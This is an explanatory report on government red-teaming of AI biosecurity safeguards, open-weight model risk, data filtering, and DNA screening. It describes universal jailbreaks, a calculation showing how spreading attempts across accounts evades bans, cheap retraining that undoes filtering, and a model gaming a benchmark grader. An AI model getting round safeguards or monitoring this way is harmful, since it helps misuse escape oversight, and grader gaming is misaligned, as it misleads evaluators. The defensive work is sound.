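Intelligence could also help establish intent, such as why the military institute in Anthropic's September report was researching a virus. Koblentz would want to find out whether the institute's country has a weapons programme, and a government is much more likely than an AI company to know.

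Governments also employ people who have spent their careers on defence against biological weapons. They can judge whether an answer is both correct and dangerous, even when that requires secret knowledge that a developer's outside experts may not have. OpenAI says it works with CAISI and UK AISI partly to gain access to this expertise.

A body that tests several companies' models can compare their safeguards. A developer can test its own safeguards thoroughly and still not know that a competitor's take ten times as long to break. If several models share a weakness, a government tester may notice it first and warn all the developers at once.

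Finally, a government body does not sell models, and it doesn't need a developer's fees or goodwill to pay its staff. ABC News compares this with car safety, where US government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. Government AI testers can run tests, but they do not set binding standards, and they publish only some of the results.

### UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards

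UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes the work as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any single launch. UK AISI's team included biosecurity experts and specialists in breaking AI safeguards, and it aimed to find universal jailbreaks.

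OpenAI gave the team far more than a customer would get:

| What OpenAI provided | How it could help the testers |
|---|---|
| Unreleased prototypes of the safeguards | They could find faults before the public used the product |
| Versions of the models with some safeguards removed | They could see what the models would reveal if those safeguards failed |
| Internal policy on biological misuse | They could judge whether an answer broke OpenAI's rules |
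| The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | They could see why a monitor had missed something |
| The option to turn off individual safeguards | They could test one layer at a time |
| An exemption from account bans | They could carry on after setting off alarms |

In each round of the work, UK AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on the testers' findings.

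UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, fixed faults in how it enforced its policies, and trained some classifiers further. It also used the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found to measure and improve its monitoring. Tests of the complete product were especially useful because they exposed configuration faults that a test of the model or a classifier alone could have missed.

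By the end, UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and triggered many alarms while developing them. OpenAI therefore expects to detect an ordinary attacker through its monitoring and ban the account before the attack is ready.

This argument is weaker when an attacker has many accounts instead of one. Suppose, for illustration, that each failed attempt carries a 5% chance of a ban and that an attacker needs 50 attempts. A single account would have only about an 8% chance of lasting that long (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). If the attacker spread the attempts over ten accounts, each would have a 77% chance of surviving its five, and losing a few would not end the project. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to recognise that the accounts belonged to the same person. Anthropic's experience with the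 platform operator who returned within days of a ban shows that this can be difficult.

Real attackers, without the testers' special access, would find the same faults much harder to discover, so a dozen reports do not mean that the public could easily have found a dozen faults. But the access also let UK AISI find in three months what might have taken outsiders much longer, so OpenAI could make its repairs first. The published account omits success rates from before and after the repairs, so readers have to rely on UK AISI's judgement of the size of the improvement, as OpenAI reports it.

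CAISI's results in the same announcement concern computer security. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent that at first seemed useless to attackers. By combining them with another kind of attack, its experts could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had also been evaluating OpenAI's models for chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, but the announcement gives no results from that work.

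### Work with Anthropic

In the same month, Anthropic published a similar account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both bodies had tested versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. One universal jailbreak they found led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that one attack would not have stopped related ones.

In June 2026, Anthropic made further commitments to the US government in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It promised to give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards for those models. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the government's testers, and the company will contribute computing power. It will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks and supply the new safeguards it builds in response,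 so that the government can test those too.

Anthropic says it also worked with the US government to develop its access programme for life scientists. The government's contribution is different here because the programme concerns which scientists should get a less restricted model. A government has some information about laboratories and their staff that a company lacks, but its involvement can also make access depend on nationality or foreign policy, as it did for a time with Mythos 5.

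### How much harder the safeguards are to break

UK AISI's broadest public evidence is in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. The British government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that the level of protection still varies between companies.

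Experts can still jailbreak leading AI systems, but it takes them longer. According to the AI Security Institute, an expert needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system as in another released six months earlier. This is an important improvement because an attacker who needs that much longer has many more chances to give up or be caught.

However, a ratio does not show how long the attack took. If an expert broke the first system in ten minutes, a 40-fold increase would mean less than seven hours for the second. That would deter a casual user but not someone prepared to spend months on a weapon. The figure also compares only two systems, which UK AISI does not present as typical. UK AISI found that only the best-protected models required longer, more sophisticated attacks, and only for certain kinds of harmful request.

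The results need not conflict with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of its later classifiers by January 2026. UK AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, and an attack on an earlier system is weak evidence that a later one has been broken. But UK AISI's record is a good reason to expect that a sufficiently skilled team will eventually bypass any new system.

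The report deliberately does not rank models or developers, so customers and ministers cannot use it to find out which safeguards are weak. UK AISI has the evidence to make that comparison, which is one of the main advantages of a government tester, but the public sees only the general trend. Naming the weakest model could point attackers towards it. It could also make the developer less willing to cooperate, and UK AISI has no legal power to require cooperation.

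### Published findings on biology

UK AISI also measures models' biology knowledge and the usefulness of their advice. It wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions that are not public, so the answers are less likely to be in models' training data. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored an average of 38%. Models first outscored them in early 2024 and later scored up to 60% higher than they did, which would be a score of about 61%.

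A study in which people without expertise wrote plans for a virology procedure is more informative about the risk from novices. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean that about 54% of the AI group did.

That is strong evidence of uplift on written tasks. Zhang and colleagues' study also found that AI greatly improved novices' answers on a computer. UK AISI went further than most written tests by having some AI-generated plans tried in a laboratory, where they proved workable. This shows that the written instructions can be good enough, but not that the novices could have followed them. In Active Site's trial, which tested people at the bench, few participants finished the core tasks with or without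 AI.

UK AISI found that models could be up to 90% better than human experts at giving advice on failed laboratory experiments. Models still had trouble with the longer task of designing a piece of DNA from start to finish. They could find the necessary information online but made mistakes when putting it together. UK AISI says it has also studied how using AI affects people's success in the laboratory and hopes to publish more of those results. They would be especially valuable because few organisations have run such trials.

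CAISI's public record on biology is thinner. In one early example, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. Their report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published that November, found that human experts did better on most types of biology question, while the model did better at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. In most cases, publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards. These findings are too old to describe current models, but they were more useful to outsiders than a general statement that the government had tested a model, because the two bodies named the model and said plainly that its safeguards had failed.

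### Access that can disappear

UK AISI's dependence on goodwill became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

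The Trump administration dropped the request in October. American developers can again give Britain early access to their models without going against their own government's wishes, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. SecureBio had only 18 days for its whole assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, so a delay of that length could use up all the time between a model's completion and its release.

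Britain could not have insisted on access without new legislation. A new law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could respond by releasing the model there later. The US government, by contrast, has most of the leading developers within its borders.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI should rely less on privileged access. They suggest that it do more research on verification and help British testing companies grow, and they point out that several other countries' institutes already use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for testing models. These are sensible ways to stay useful, but they would not replace early access in biology, because testers who have only the public product cannot check each layer of safeguards separately or find faults before release.

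### CAISI in 2026

CAISI's main difficulties have come from its own government. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

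Critics worry that political appointees could change or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both are possible, and a small agency that nobody consults would not protect the public. But the critics' worry is harder to dismiss because CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. If it still published, outsiders could look for signs of interference, such as a sudden change in what it tested or how it described a failure. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

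The White House has been similarly secretive about its plans for testing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which government agencies use classified tests to identify the most capable models. Participating developers may have to wait up to 30 days while the government examines such a model before they give it to their first trusted partners. The process concerns cyber capabilities, so it does not fill the gap in biology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

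Some biology results have to stay secret, but a government could still publish which models it tested, how long it tested them, what access it had, and whether the developer fixed the faults. OpenAI's account of UK AISI's work gives much of this information without hazardous detail.

Time also limits testing. A 30-day review allows for knowledge tests and a serious attempt to break the safeguards, but not for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, in which participants worked for eight weeks. Continuing access, like that OpenAI gave UK AISI, partly solves this problem because testers can prepare on earlier versions and resume testing after launch. This helps only if the developer agrees to act on what they find later.

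### Who can hold back a model

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a developer to delay a release, however bad its findings. Governments can still exert pressure. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that in July 2026 the administration began deciding which companies could use the newest models before a wider release. It had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

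The European Union has clearer powers. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The United States used a less targeted measure on 12 June, when it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a cybersecurity report. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

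CAISI tested the safeguards in the Fable 5 dispute. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers examined both the original and the improved cybersecurity safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the government had removed a model from the market over safeguards that its own experts rated highly. The experts may have reached that view only after the controls were in place, but the case still shows how weak the connection is between a technical finding and a decision to restrict a model.

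Anthropic says part of the problem is that there is no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has proposed rating each one on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic designed the scale for cybersecurity, and it would need some changes for biology. A jailbreak that adds little for a trained virologist might add a great deal for a novice, so the first rating would depend on who the attacker was. Unless CAISI or UK AISI helped to set the scale, the companies would be writing the standard by which governments judged their products.

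## What about models without these safeguards?

A government tester can help a company strengthen its safeguards, but those safeguards apply only to the company's own service. Someone Anthropic blocks or bans can try another company's chatbot or an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

A person who runs a downloaded model can avoid the classifiers and monitoring, which run on the developer's computers, and remove the learned refusals with further training. Chan and colleagues report that researchers have recovered information about pandemic agents from an open-weight model in this way. Many open-weight models are also more permissive to begin with. The best one in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts, although nobody had tampered with it.

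A developer can correct a fault in a closed model for everyone, but it cannot recall an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, weigh this risk against the benefits of open weights, which help researchers and give more people access to powerful tools. For example, a small laboratory that fails a company's vetting can still use an open-weight model.

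### How far open-weight models trail

Most estimates of the gap between open and closed models cover general ability rather than biology. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January. CAISI tested one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, because the public questions may have been in a model's training data.

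The most recent figure for biology comes from LatchBio, a company that sells software for biological data. Its July 2026 paper, *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of the paper's benchmarks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, which suggests a lag of about five months. But the benchmarks cover drug research and the analysis of large data sets, not virology. Kimi K3 also spent much of its effort guessing which answers the grader would accept, so its scores may overstate its usefulness.

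Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their strictest biological safeguards to models released in May and July 2025. If the general estimates hold for biology, even a ten-month lag means that anyone can now download an open-weight model of similar ability. The Active Site trial offers some reassurance, because it used models from the same period and found no significant increase in the number of novices who finished the core laboratory tasks. The result is much less reassuring about the open-weight models of spring 2027. If the lag stays the same, those could match Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic still limits to vetted users.

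### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can remove a model's refusals, its developer can still try to limit the dangerous knowledge it contains. The leading test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between UK AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents on dual-use biology. The models were otherwise alike.

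The researchers first searched for those documents using a list of technical terms. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8% of the text in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A less strict version used a classifier in the final phase to recover harmless documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

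The researchers then tested the models with questions on relatively harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test just by picking the longest answer, so they removed questions that models could guess from the options alone. They also used a format in which models could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Scores for general knowledge and common sense showed no clear decline. Still, the filters removed a lot of ordinary science, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that standard tests may miss some of the effects.

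Filtering also withstood much more retraining than earlier methods, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Retraining on unrelated text, which a company might do to adapt a model to its business, quickly undid the protections the researchers had added after training but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

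The result is impressive compared with earlier methods, but 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. A later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), estimates that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting that text could be the harder part, and note that the harmless stand-in data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

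A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it, which is the known weakness of filtering. The filtered models in the study answered well when the relevant passage came with the question. The harm is limited because a person who has found the right passage may not need much help from a model. Disrupting the model's processing of dangerous subjects, another technique, partly made up for this weakness, but no defence in the study withstood every combination of attacks.

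The same weakness could be useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dual-use knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. A jailbreak by anyone else would then reveal less.

Glarou and Jaggi went further in *DETER* (November 2026). They filtered the training text and also interrupted normal training with steps that made the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. Retraining their one-billion-parameter model then took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. If computing costs rose by a factor of 20 for the *Deep Ignorance* models, a retraining attack would still cost less than $2,000. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their method on medical knowledge, so they have not yet shown that a developer could suppress a narrow, dangerous part of biology and leave medicine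 intact.

### Tools that cannot refuse

Biological design tools are AI models trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. A scientist might enter a protein sequence and get back a prediction of how a mutation would affect it. The input contains no written request or stated purpose. Chan and colleagues point out that refusal training requires a model that can represent intent and decline a request, which these tools generally cannot do.

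One survey found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Almost as many came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Of the leading tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. That percentage is based on few tools, probably eight out of 13, since the survey examined 57 leading tools and BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the share with high misuse potential at 23%. BISI also reports that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

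The most common safeguard is to exclude some data from training. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Maiwald and colleagues, from UK AISI, SecureBio, Oxford and elsewhere, tested how well this approach works for proteins. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

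Excluding viral proteins from the training data worked at first. As the models grew, those trained without these proteins gained only 36% of the normal improvement in predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% of the improvement for other proteins. Retraining on the missing data then restored almost all the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even with the largest model. This cost rose with model size, so exclusion might work better for much larger models. All these results measure prediction accuracy, not the ability to cause harm.

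One finding supports controls on data. The models learned little about an excluded family of viruses from the remaining families, so someone without the missing sequences would have trouble restoring a model's ability with that family. Chan and colleagues describe a proposal to grade biological data by its potential for misuse and restrict the most sensitive data. This could protect new data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

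Retraining also takes skill, which has probably held some people back. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI coding assistants are reducing the skill needed. A general-purpose model could therefore help someone weaken the safeguards on a specialised one without answering any questions about pathogens.

Managed access avoids the retraining problem because the developer keeps the weights. Users send sequences to a website and receive results, and the developer can check users' identities, screen the output and withdraw access. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's spring survey of the field (NTI, 2026) describes a growing number of companies that offer biological design this way. It also warns that restricted access can make it harder for outsiders to learn what a model can do.

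Developers need to assess a model before publishing its weights, because they cannot correct a mistake later. Researchers at several universities have warned that developers often release biological models without even basic safety assessments, Bettelheim and Owens report. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes a more demanding review of its open-weight language model gpt-oss. OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, as an attacker might, and found that the retrained model still did worse than o3, which had not reached the High threshold. The same approach could work for design tools, though Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet translates these tools' performance into biological risk.

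### Screening DNA orders

Someone with a dangerous design still has to turn it into physical DNA, usually by ordering it from a company. The company may check the customer and compare the sequence with a database of dangerous ones. Unlike a model's refusal, these checks do not depend on which AI model the customer used, or whether they used one at all. They cannot stop someone who already has a natural pathogen.

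Comparing DNA orders with known sequences is less reliable when AI has designed a new sequence. Chan and colleagues describe research in which some screening software missed AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins, though revised software detected many more of them. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies that make DNA also assess what a sequence would do and share warnings about suspicious orders. Benchtop DNA machines, which bypass these companies, would need built-in screening. Confidentiality need not prevent screening, since one system, SecureDNA, checks orders against a database of hazards without revealing the customer's sequence or the database's contents.

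Legal requirements lag behind the technology. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues still listed the lack of a binding system for verifying DNA synthesis as a gap:

- **United States:** A 2024 framework tied screening to federal research funding, and an executive order of May 2025 called for its revision. In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would make screening a legal duty. NTI considered the bill the most significant policy development in its spring survey.
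- **United Kingdom:** The government published guidance in October 2024 that asks companies to screen orders but does not compel them.
- **European Union:** The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

A funding condition does not apply to privately funded buyers, and voluntary guidance leaves careful companies competing with careless ones. Legal requirements would address both problems, but only in the countries that adopt them.

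### Preventing accidents and containing outbreaks

Biosafety measures protect against accidents, including those of well-meaning hobbyists who get sound advice from a chatbot but handle a dangerous sample carelessly. GovAI proposes that developers require users to prove they meet biosafety standards before giving them access to high-risk models. It also proposes a central register of accidents and near misses, checks by insurers and funders, and containment rules that specify when automated laboratories must stop an experiment. Such measures can also expose unauthorised work, though a secret laboratory would ignore them.

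Governments can also restrict the research itself. In July 2026 the United States banned federal support for certain dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or enhanced properties. Like the screening framework, the ban works through federal money.

Outbreak detection covers natural disease, accidents and attacks. Early warning is valuable because infections can multiply quickly. If cases double every five days, for example, detecting an outbreak 20 days (four doublings) sooner means starting the response with one-sixteenth as many cases. AI can help by recognising pathogens in genetic samples, choosing where to test wastewater, and predicting which mutations might escape immunity. But Chan and colleagues caution that surveillance coverage is uneven and reference databases are incomplete, so laboratories and human experts still have to check the alerts.

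Vaccines, treatments and protective equipment can limit the harm from an attack that earlier defences failed to stop. They cannot help the first victims, and Chan and colleagues describe public-health agencies as under-resourced. A filter that blocks too much can weaken this defence by hindering the scientists who develop vaccines and treatments.

### Do strict closed models still matter?

Critics can argue that strict safeguards mainly burden honest users. Someone who wants to avoid the safeguards can switch to a more permissive model, as the operator of the research platform in Anthropic's September report did. A scientist whose employer has approved only one AI service doesn't have that option.

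The case for strict models is that they restrict access to the strongest abilities and make misuse harder. A novice using a weaker model may get worse advice and not notice the errors. Running a large open-weight model also takes expensive hardware or a hosting company, which may have its own rules. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, whereas governments mostly have to deter a state programme. Closed services also keep records that can reveal misuse, and Anthropic could not have found its five cases if the scientists had run a model on their own computers.

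Closed models' lead over open-weight models also gives defenders time. UK AISI makes this argument about cybersecurity, where defenders can use the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The argument is weaker in biology. A software company can sometimes fix a fault in a day, but new screening laws and better disease surveillance may take years, and the lead is probably less than a year.

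Safeguards are therefore easiest to justify where the newest closed models can give help that open-weight models cannot. Developers could check this by giving both the same requests and asking biologists to compare the answers. Where an open-weight model already answers an ordinary dual-use question as well as a closed one, blocking the question adds little security and slows scientists down. A stricter rule makes sense for the highest-risk topics, because an open-weight model's answer may be incomplete or wrong, and a better model could correct it.
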